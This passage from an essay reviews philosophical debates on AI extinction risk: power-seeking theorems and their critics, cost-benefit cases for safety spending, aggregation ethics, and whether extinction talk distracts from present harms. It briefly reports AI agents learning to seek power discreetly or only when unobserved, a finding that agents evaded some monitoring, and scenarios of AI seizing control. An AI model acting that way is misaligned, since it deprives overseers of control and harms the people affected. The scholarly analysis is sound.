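In his next objection, he imagines that engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has 90 states and the outside world has nine, the best state will be in Dreamland in ten out of eleven random arrangements. By the reasoning of the theorems, most agents would go there and stay, so engineers would have an easy way to make AI safe. If that seems absurd, it is presumably because a sophisticated agent would see that the 90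 states are all much the same. But then we can't learn much by counting states, as the argument about shutdown does.

Finally, Thorstad questions whether shuffled rewards are relevant to real agents. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. But his values came from his upbringing and his ability to learn about morality, so it does not follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal. He thinks a superintelligent machine with reasonably good training would be in a similar position.

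The objections to the theorems are convincing, and Dreamland in particular shows how much the results depend on how a modeller divides up the world. The comparison between a machine's training and a human upbringing is more doubtful. Thorstad had human parents and a brain that evolved for living with other people. No one yet knows how much of what such a person learns about right and wrong will carry over to a machine in situations its developers never tested.

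### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad may be asking for more than the argument requires. His strongest claim is about a "wide range" of agents, but Carlsmith says only that some misaligned systems will seek power. Suppose companies deploy 500 very powerful systems, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being disastrously misaligned. The chance that at least one is disastrously misaligned would be 39 per cent. In reality the systems would not be independent, since many would be copies of the same model, and the harmless ones might help to stop a dangerous one. Thorstad could also ask what the one-in-a-thousand figure is based on. But he cannot establish that the danger is negligible just by showing that most AI agents would not try to take over.

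Another argument for expecting AI to seek power does not involve random goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that acquiring power often helps a system produce results that people reward. For instance, an AI agent running a business might earn more by getting access to extra accounts, and its training would then reinforce whatever led it to do so. Trainers can penalise this when they notice it, but they may end up teaching the agent to seek power discreetly, or only when nobody is watching. In a 2023 experiment, language models fine-tuned to maximise a game's reward took the most power-seeking actions in it.

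This answers Thorstad's point about the old lady more directly than any theorem could. He says good training makes bad values unlikely, and the reply is that ordinary commercial training may reward the behaviour people should fear. Researchers can test this claim by comparing what agents do when monitored and unmonitored. METR's finding that agents could avoid some of OpenAI's monitoring shows that trainers could miss an agent that had learned to exploit the gaps, though it does not show that any agent had.

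Christian Tarsney gives the most careful formal reply in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He drops the assumption that agents collect rewards from states over time. Instead, he describes an agent's position by the lotteries open to it, where a lottery gives a probability for each possible final outcome. One position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others, and that nothing else is known about its goals. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, because it can lose nothing and may gain something. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that position.

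Survival is the simplest application. The only lottery available to a destroyed agent is the one that results from doing nothing, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by staying idle.

Tarsney also proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will probably choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and give the other three equal chances. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's chance to a half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest will choose the first position, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second, because its chance of getting it rises from a third to a half. Ranking one position as more powerful therefore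 can't predict the choice of an agent whose goals are unknown. Real decisions usually involve trade-offs like this, so Tarsney accepts that the general tendency to seek power may often predict very little.

The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Nearly every agent would find that attractive, whatever its goals. Suppose such power is worth 0.98 to an agent on a scale from 0 to 1, and a failed attempt to get it is worth 0. If the agent expects only 0.4 from leaving things as they are, it will try if its chance of success is above about 41 per cent. If it expects 0.9, it will need a chance of about 92 per cent. An AI system with modest wishes that people already satisfy would have little to gain from seizing power, which is a reason to care about its goals as well as its abilities.

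Tarsney does not claim to have shown that advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous. He leaves open whether alignment will be difficult, and notes that AI agents may predictably have values that make them averse to seeking power. An agent can also gain power in his sense without taking it from anyone, like a diner whose easygoing friends will accept whatever pizza he suggests. When agents want different things and will not defer to one another, one agent's gain is more likely to be another's loss. But he thinks that knowing power is useful might not help us much in predicting what agents would do in a world of many rivals, none of which could hope for anything like absolute power.

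## Does priority for extinction risk depend on utilitarianism or longtermism?

Agreeing on how dangerous AI is would not settle how much a society should give up to reduce the danger. Ober and Tasioulas suggest that the ethical part of their argument may matter more than their doubts about forecasts and paper clip scenarios. They contest two assumptions, utilitarianism and the equal importance of people who might live thousands of years from now, and write that the weight people give to existential risk "often depends" on such premises. For the second, they cite William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

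This describes the literature fairly, since many of the best-known writers on existential risk are longtermists. But the word "often" leaves open whether someone could reach the same conclusion from other premises. If they could, refuting utilitarianism and longtermism would do little to show that the worry is over-hyped.

The assumption about future people also conflates two ideas. The first is that future people's interests deserve equal weight. If a company buries waste that will leak in 3,000 years and poison a village, it is hard to see why the date should make those deaths matter less. The second, which many people doubt, is that it is a loss if future people never exist. The longtermist case against extinction needs the second idea, because extinction would prevent future people from existing. Ober and Tasioulas object to the first, which is easier to defend.

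### Counting only people alive today

About 8 billion people are alive. Cutting the chance that they all die by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, saves 8 million lives in expectation. The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, so it doesn't require longtermism. It doesn't require full utilitarianism either, since a person can think saving lives is important without thinking that morality consists only of maximising welfare.

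*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to government spending. Neither author is hostile to longtermism. Elliott Thornley was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Carl Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, the main funder of the Future of Humanity Institute. But they think democratic governments cannot base policy on the longtermist argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. They therefore ask how much the United States would spend on preventing catastrophes if it applied the cost-benefit analysis it already uses for road safety.

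Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population under 9 billion, an American's chance of dying in one is at least five in nine. Lowering the risk over a decade by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at about $7 million to $16.5 million. They put the gain at $646 billion, using the lowest figure and discounting at 7 per cent a year as if every benefit arrived at the end of the decade. They estimate the cost at less than $400 billion, mostly for protection against pandemics. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the gain to them alone would be about $517 billion.

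The weakest figure is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of possible worlds that vary in whatever people are uncertain about in the real one, and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. But this is an educated guess, and if the true reduction were 0.05 points, the programme would fail their most cautious version of the test.

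The AI part is easier to justify, because they allow at most about $10 billion for research on AI safety and governance. By the same arithmetic, the benefits to Americans now alive would cover that sum if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe within the decade by about one in 50,000. A sceptic can reply that the danger from AI this decade is smaller than that, or that research wouldn't reduce it. Both are factual objections that a utilitarian could also make.

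### What the budget adds together

The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, officials value one life saved among them at $7 million. This method adds up preferences across people, which Tasioulas objects to in the case of the arena.

The budget, however, distributes gains and losses differently from the arena. A cost of $400 billion comes to about $1,200 for each of 330 million Americans, and on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures each would get a reduction in risk worth about $1,960. Real taxes fall unevenly, and richer people can pay more for safety, so some people would pay more than their reduction in risk is worth to them. But nobody has to die for the others' benefit, so a person can reject the Roman spectacle and still vote for the budget.

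Adding up small benefits becomes much harder to defend when the same money could have saved someone who is otherwise certain to die.

### Curran on small risks and certain deaths

Emma Curran, whom the Institute for Ethics in AI lists as a departmental lecturer in ethics, has worked on this conflict. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a philanthropist called Arthur who can fund either treatment for ten dying patients or AI security research. The research would cut the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million for each person in a country of 100 million. It would save 50 lives in expectation, while the treatment would save ten.

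Anyone who simply adds up lives will choose the research. Curran considers the view that such adding is sometimes wrong, and explains it with a driverless train heading for an unconscious man on the track. Stopping the train would make its passengers late. Letting the man die seems wrong however many passengers there are, partly because no one experiences the total of their delays.

Fully non-aggregative views compare people's claims in pairs and give priority to whoever has the strongest claim. Each of Arthur's patients will almost certainly die without treatment, while each citizen's chance of survival would rise by one in two million. The patients therefore take priority, however large the country is.

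Partially aggregative views allow claims to be added together if each is strong enough to compare with the strongest claim on the other side. Ten people facing paralysis in all four limbs might together outweigh one person facing death, but no number of headaches would. To find out whether a tiny risk of death gives someone a strong enough claim, Curran asks whether they could refuse to bear that risk for another person's sake. In her example, a man sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road, and he would be wrong to stay put just because crossing carries a very small risk of being run over. Curran infers that the citizens' tiny risks can't be weighed against the patients' near-certain deaths.

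Curran thinks the citizens' claims are still too weak if Arthur looks at what will happen instead of at each person's prospects. If the citizens' risks were independent, like the risk of a rare disease, he could expect the research to save about 50 of them. Nobody would know who they were, but each would have as much at stake as a patient. An AI catastrophe of the kind Curran has in mind, however, would kill either everyone in the country or nobody. No possible outcome contains 50 deaths, so Arthur can't tell the patients that he let them die to save 50 others. He is almost certain that the research will save nobody, so Curran discounts each possible death by the near-certainty that the research will make no difference to it.

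Curran's argument includes a developed account of when adding up benefits is wrong, which Ober and Tasioulas's essay lacks. She grants, for the sake of argument, that future people have the same kinds of claims as people alive today, but argues that their claims are weak because present actions can change their chances so little. She had set out the argument by 2022, in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, while she was at Cambridge, so it did not originate at the institute.

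The same reasoning also weakens the case for ordinary disaster prevention. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing a city of 10 million. Money could either fund an engineering project that removes the danger, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, or cure one patient, Donald. Comparing claims one by one favours curing Donald, which Curran agrees is hard to accept.

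She offers two solutions. First, a government that protects many towns from many hazards can expect the whole programme to save lives eventually, even if most of the projects turn out to be unnecessary. Second, engineers often know that their methods work. Good evacuation plans will save people when a volcano erupts, and an eruption becomes likely over a long enough period. She thinks attempts to prevent catastrophes in the far future are different, because people have so little power to affect the outcome, whatever the underlying danger. She admits that her first solution has gaps. For example, on the strictest view, saving one patient would still take priority over a programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives, and useless projects could be justified merely because they belong to a successful programme.

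How much this counts against work on AI depends on how large the risk is and how much anyone can reduce it. Curran's citizens each gain a one-in-two-million chance, whereas the people in the 8-billion calculation each gain one in a thousand. Many people would excuse a bystander who refused to take a one-in-a-thousand risk of death to save a stranger. If they are right, claims to a one-in-a-thousand chance may be strong enough to add together, and 8 billion of them would outweigh the claims of a great many patients. On the strictest view, we should still save one patient rather than 8 million people in expectation, which seems a good reason to reject that view.

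It also matters who bears the burden. Arthur's patients die if he funds the research. A law that delays a dangerous AI model by six months mostly burdens the company and its customers, and a customer's claim to a better product sooner is much weaker than anyone's claim against a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. If we compare individuals' claims, the delay would be easy to justify, unless the model would have helped to find a cure for someone who could not wait. Someone who refuses to add up benefits can therefore support strict regulation of AI even if they oppose spending on research.

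Curran doesn't treat her argument as a simple refutation of longtermism, and she allows that readers may take it as evidence against views that restrict adding. She thinks a plausible theory should require saving the man on the track and also permit people to work on catastrophic risks, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

### Thorstad's model

David Thorstad accepts far more of the longtermists' ethics but argues that their conclusion still doesn't follow. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he adds up the value of future centuries as they do and shows that reducing the risk of extinction can be less valuable when that risk is high.

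In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity has a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)² of surviving the next as well, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20 per cent, this comes to 4*v*, or only four centuries' worth of value. Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for those that follow, which makes *v*/*r* in total. The gain from the action is

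*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.1*v*. Cutting a 2 per cent risk by a tenth adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50*v* because humanity can expect to last much longer, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. A reduction of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Going from 20 to 19 per cent gains 0.05*v*, while going from 2 to 1 per cent gains 0.5*v*.

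A tenth of the value of a century of human life is still enormous. Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, so that even a tiny reduction outweighs helping people now. On this model, an action that cut the risk by one trillionth would be worth a trillionth of the century's value, and he thinks lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

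More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing the risk less than one might expect. If an action reduced the risk by a tenth in every future century, the gain would be only five-ninths of *v* at a 20 per cent risk per century. If the value of each century grew with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 4.5*v* at a 20 per cent risk, but nearly 50,000*v* at a 0.2 per cent risk.

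### If the danger passes

The best reply is that the risk may not stay high. According to the time of perils hypothesis, humanity is in unusual danger now but will be much safer if it survives. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one. Surviving this century would then be worth about 10,000*v*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, but that gain is worth about 200*v*, or 2,000 times as much as when the risk stays constant.

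The result depends heavily on how soon and how completely the danger passes. The table applies Thorstad's formula to a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, with the risk at 20 per cent until the danger passes.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
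| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 27*v* | 3*v* |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Someone could act on the hypothesis without being sure of it. A 1 per cent chance of the 200*v* case is worth 2*v*, which is 20 times the answer from the simple model. Thorstad has conceded in an online discussion that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version would, on many assumptions, make reducing the risk astronomically valuable. That version would have to be much stronger than any in the table, since a millionth of 200*v* is only 0.0002*v*. The argument would then rest on a tiny probability of a vast reward, and many philosophers distrust decisions made on that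 basis.

A fall from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent is a 2,000-fold reduction, so it needs a powerful cause. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, and the philosopher Toby Ord hopes it will develop virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce the risk by that much. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people united with all the others, its government would have 20 times as many people to protect. For China or India, which each have more than 15 per cent, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Even if the risk fell by a factor of 20, it would still be 1 per cent, and the gain would be at most 2*v*.

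Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model gives a more precise reason for hope. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments, but objects that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, but each country would prefer others to pay for the world's safety.

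Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at about one in 10,000, and total existential risk at one in six. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a machine that had taken control of Earth.

Thorstad leaves open whether AI could end the danger. This is the most important gap in his argument, because many people who expect a safer future expect AI to bring it about. Ord attributes 10 percentage points of this century's risk to AI. If engineers permanently solved alignment, nearly 7 points would remain, so AI would also have to protect people from engineered diseases and other threats. Nick Bostrom has suggested that a single power might manage all such risks. That would be a dreadful remedy by humanistic standards, and if people could never regain control of their own affairs, it would itself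 be an existential catastrophe. Better vaccines and ways of verifying treaties would be far more welcome, but nobody has shown that they could make the world 2,000 times safer.

### What survives without longtermism

The present-lives case does not depend on how this debate turns out. Thorstad himself says that his model does little to challenge measures that are worth their cost to people alive today. If Shulman and Thornley are even roughly right about what safety research can achieve, a government that gave no weight to future generations should still spend much more on it. Such a government should also adopt regulation that reduces a serious risk of death at a modest cost to companies and customers.

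Without longtermism, extinction largely loses its special importance compared with other huge disasters. Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. With today's population, the first war would kill nearly 8 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. Longtermists think the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all future lives.

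This affects which dangers take priority. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5 per cent, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1 per cent. Someone concerned only with people now alive should therefore rank nuclear war higher relative to AI than a longtermist would. Refuges in which a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation would lose most of their appeal, since they would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would still let governments build them if citizens wanted to pay. An average of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

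People can also care about extinction for reasons unrelated to maximising welfare. Extinction would end every family, culture and tradition, and leave unfinished what earlier generations began in science and art. These reasons fit Tasioulas's pluralism rather well, and they may matter to the public. In a 2019 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped out humanity. The figure rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when people were asked to suppose that life in the future would be much better than now.

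Ober and Tasioulas are therefore right about the most extreme claims. Without longtermism, it is very hard to argue that a tiny reduction in extinction risk should take precedence over addressing poverty or injustice today. But AI safety can deserve a high priority without deserving absolute priority, and rejecting utilitarianism and longtermism doesn't show that governments already give it too much. Whether they do depends mainly on how large the risk is and how much it would cost to reduce.

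## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Preventing extinction could take a society's time as well as its money. Ministers, journalists and voters have limited time, and some critics, including Tasioulas, think that worrying about a future catastrophe leaves less of it for people whom AI already harms.

The complaint can mean four things. Talk of extinction might take up public attention, take research money, lead to bad regulation, or serve companies that want to avoid regulation. Each claim needs its own evidence. For instance, a company might try to distract legislators and fail.

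### Who makes the complaint

Tasioulas made the claims about attention and company motives in an interview with *The Greek Herald*, an Australian newspaper. Karagiannis's *Greek Australian philosopher John Tasioulas on Artificial Intelligence and ethics* gives no date, but Tasioulas probably spoke between May and December 2023. He mentions a recent lecture at Princeton, which the James Madison Program's *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and a Right to a Human Decision* (2023) dates to 1 May 2023. He also hopes to hold a conference in Athens "next summer", and the University of Oxford's *Watch John Tasioulas and Josh Ober discuss AI white paper* dates that event to 20 June 2024.

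He told Karagiannis that the technology industry dominated discussion of AI, strongly resisted regulation and often tried to divert attention from what AI does "here and now" to "highly speculative scenarios of existential risk". He also blamed journalists for writing clickbait about a robot apocalypse instead of covering surveillance, the harvesting of personal data, and employers who replace workers for small gains in productivity. In the same interview, however, he called global regulation vital because of the "acute risk of a disastrous AI arms race" between the United States and China.

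Other people with ties to the institute have made related arguments. In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published a short article in *Science* called *AI safety on whose terms?* They complained that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They mainly objected to a purely technical idea of safety, and wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Engineers can train a chatbot to refuse to write fraudulent emails, for example, but whether pensioners lose their savings also depends on banks and the police.

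Lazar and Nelson thought this approach was necessary for both current and future dangers, so they were not really arguing that talk of extinction is a distraction. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting that Lazar helped to organise that November between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, objected to the broader meaning of safety. He told Semafor for *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that it was absurd to use one term for threats to civilisation and for the diversity of AI-generated pictures. He had a point, because an agency responsible for both could report progress on safety after improving only the diversity of pictures.

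Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, puts more weight on harms that people have already suffered. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They misclassified up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (Buolamwini, 2023) gives examples with worse consequences, such as software that wrongly identifies people as criminal suspects and self-driving cars that fail to detect pedestrians. She calls people whom AI harms in such ways "excoded", and includes anyone who is refused housing because of a tenant-screening algorithm. She argues that treating hypothetical harms as more important shifts money and legislators' attention away from these people. She also wants to keep AI out of weapons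 because such weapons would be lethal, not because she expects a superintelligence to take control of them.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the Institute for Ethics in AI, writes about prediction as a form of power. The institute describes her 2026 book, *Prophecy*, as exploring that power from ancient oracles to AI. Predictions about people can come true because somebody acts on them. If a bank's program predicts that a borrower will default, the bank may charge a higher rate, and the higher payments may cause the default.

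Predictions about AI can work similarly. If investors and governments believe that AGI is inevitable, they may fund it and stop asking whether to allow it. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, calls this attitude technological determinism and finds it among both optimists and pessimists. Tasioulas objected to it too, telling Karagiannis that people should not talk of "preparing" for AI as if they were spectators. But someone who warns of extinction usually hopes to prevent it, and so to make the prediction false. The prediction most likely to fulfil itself is that a rival will build dangerous AI anyway, because believing it gives each company a reason to hurry.

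### Public attention

*Big bang, low bar* notes that in 2023 the risk of human extinction from AI came up in the White House, in 10 Downing Street and at the president's lectern in the European Parliament. That does not show that anyone became less concerned about anything else.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people recruited online. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite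 real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Depending on the experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Reading about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points. Participants thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones.

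One result suggested that talk of extinction does distract from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than the control group did. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing. In the last experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher than in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 now looks unlikely for Americans. The last experiment had no British participants, so it is less informative about them.

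These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about attention in Tasioulas's sense, because participants can rate every danger highly, while newspapers and parliamentary committees have limited space and time. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than months of news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

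### Research money

The charge about money is plausible because some of the sums are large. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, once the main funder of the Future of Humanity Institute, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest, including its effects on democracy, rights and workers. The two figures cover different periods and don't show which kind of research is better funded overall.

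Even a complete set of totals would not settle the question. Suppose foundations spend $10 million a year on algorithmic bias and nothing on alignment. A new donor then gives alignment $50 million that would otherwise have bought malaria nets. Bias's share of the money falls from 100 to 17 per cent, though researchers who study it have lost nothing. But if one of the original foundations moves $4 million from bias to alignment, those researchers lose 40 per cent of their funding. Open Philanthropy's other main causes have included global health, farm animals and pandemics, so if its alignment grants displaced other spending, they probably drew mostly on those causes.

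*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found the distraction argument largely unsupported, partly because organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding as concern about extinction grew. One co-author, Carina Prunkl, gave her affiliation as Utrecht University. Another works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he has an interest in the answer.

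Some losses might still not show up in grant totals. A graduate student who might have studied tenant screening may choose alignment because it offers better fellowships. Loi and colleagues also see competition within safety research, and worry that projects on extinction leave too little for problems such as chatbots that manipulate people's emotions. The cuts to trust and safety teams that Lazar and Nelson describe come closest to a direct transfer of resources. But technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff in 2022 and 2023, and nobody has shown that these teams would have survived if their employers had worried less about extinction.

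### Laws

Lawmakers could focus so much on regulating future AI that they neglect the AI in use now. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign of this up to 2024. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which was a setback for people concerned about present harms, but he cited innovation and American leadership as his reasons, not the risk of extinction.

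Legislators have since acted on both kinds of danger. In September 2025, Newsom signed a law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Two weeks later he signed another that requires companion chatbot companies to adopt procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, regulates its use in hiring, lending and policing, and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

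Critics have a better argument in the EU's timetable. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Three months later, the European Commission proposed to postpone the rules on hiring, lending and other high-risk uses by up to 16 months. Job applicants would therefore wait longer for protection from hiring programs that unfairly reject them. But the Commission's reasons were that technical standards were not ready and that companies needed relief from red tape, so business lobbying is a more likely cause of the proposal than fear of superintelligence.

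People who worry about extinction have sought influence too. Loi and colleagues point out that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led a series of nine AI forums in the US Senate. They had access, but extinction does not seem to have crowded out everything else at the forums. One was about alignment and "doomsday scenarios", while others covered work, elections, privacy and copyright.

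The complaint about regulation is more convincing when it concerns the design of a particular law. Newsom said the bill he vetoed overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be equally disruptive. A rule that applies only to models trained with enormous computing power does not help a tenant rejected by a simple program. She needs a different law, which legislators might not pass if they thought they had already dealt with AI.

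Some measures would address both present harms and the risk of extinction. Writing in TIME in 2023, Brauner and Chan recommended independent audits, which had already uncovered bias in facial recognition and might one day detect a system trying to escape human control. Other measures involve a choice between the two aims. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data. This may reduce present harms, but some people who worry about extinction would expect it to achieve little.

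### Companies' motives

Several critics besides Tasioulas suspect that companies talk about extinction because it suits them. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 blog post in which David Thorstad argued that such talk lets companies appear concerned about safety while facing less pressure over the harms they cause now. Loi and colleagues add that the danger does not threaten near-term profits, because companies keep their profits if AI stays under control and nobody will care about profits if it doesn't.

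Swoboda and colleagues reply that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened people usually want more of it. Tobacco and energy companies instead played down the dangers of their products. The reply works best against the idea that companies want no rules at all. A company might still welcome rules it had helped write, or rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

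Events in autumn 2026 tested the suspicion. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, would be easy to game.

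A company that mentioned extinction only to escape restraint would be unlikely to propose limits on its own most important product. But the proposal is for an agreement among companies, which might help them argue that stricter laws were unnecessary. The agreement would also barely constrain them if they set the first limit well above anything they expected to build soon, and it doesn't address tenant screening or false arrests. The proposal therefore fits sincere concern and self-interest about equally well, and the same people may well have both motives.

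Companies' responses to binding laws are more informative. OpenAI opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, although the bill addressed the catastrophes OpenAI's leaders had warned of. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed the law that Newsom signed the following year. Tasioulas's description of the industry as strongly resistant to regulation therefore fits some companies better than others.

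Companies also have reasons to dismiss the risk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among those who thought speculation about the future was drawing attention away from current problems. Meta also opposed the California bill. If a suspicious motive were enough to discredit the warning about extinction, it would also discredit the distraction argument when Clegg made it.

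It isn't enough to discredit either, because a speaker's interest in a claim may make their word worthless as evidence, but doesn't make it evidence against the claim. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and an 80 per cent chance that a company would issue a warning whether or not the danger was real. A warning should then leave her estimate at 10 per cent. She would have reason to lower it only if companies were more likely to issue warnings when there was no danger.

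She should look instead at people with less to gain and at evidence she can check. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely about the dangers. Academics and members of civil society groups signed that year's public statement on extinction alongside company executives. They could all be wrong, but the fact that Altman runs a company doesn't show that they are.

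### What "near-term" and "long-term" leave out

The distraction argument assumes that present harms and future catastrophes are separate subjects. Prunkl and Whittlestone questioned that division in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), before ChatGPT made the dispute famous. Prunkl was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Jess Whittlestone was at Cambridge. They argued that people use "near-term" and "long-term" to express four distinctions at once. These distinctions, all matters of degree, are between existing AI and much more advanced AI, between effects that society will feel soon and effects far in the future, between well-understood problems and speculative ones, and between extreme dangers and those of any size.

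Confusing them has led people to argue past each other. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut Nick Bostrom in 2016 with a survey suggesting that few experts expected superintelligence soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on that timing. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem in advance.

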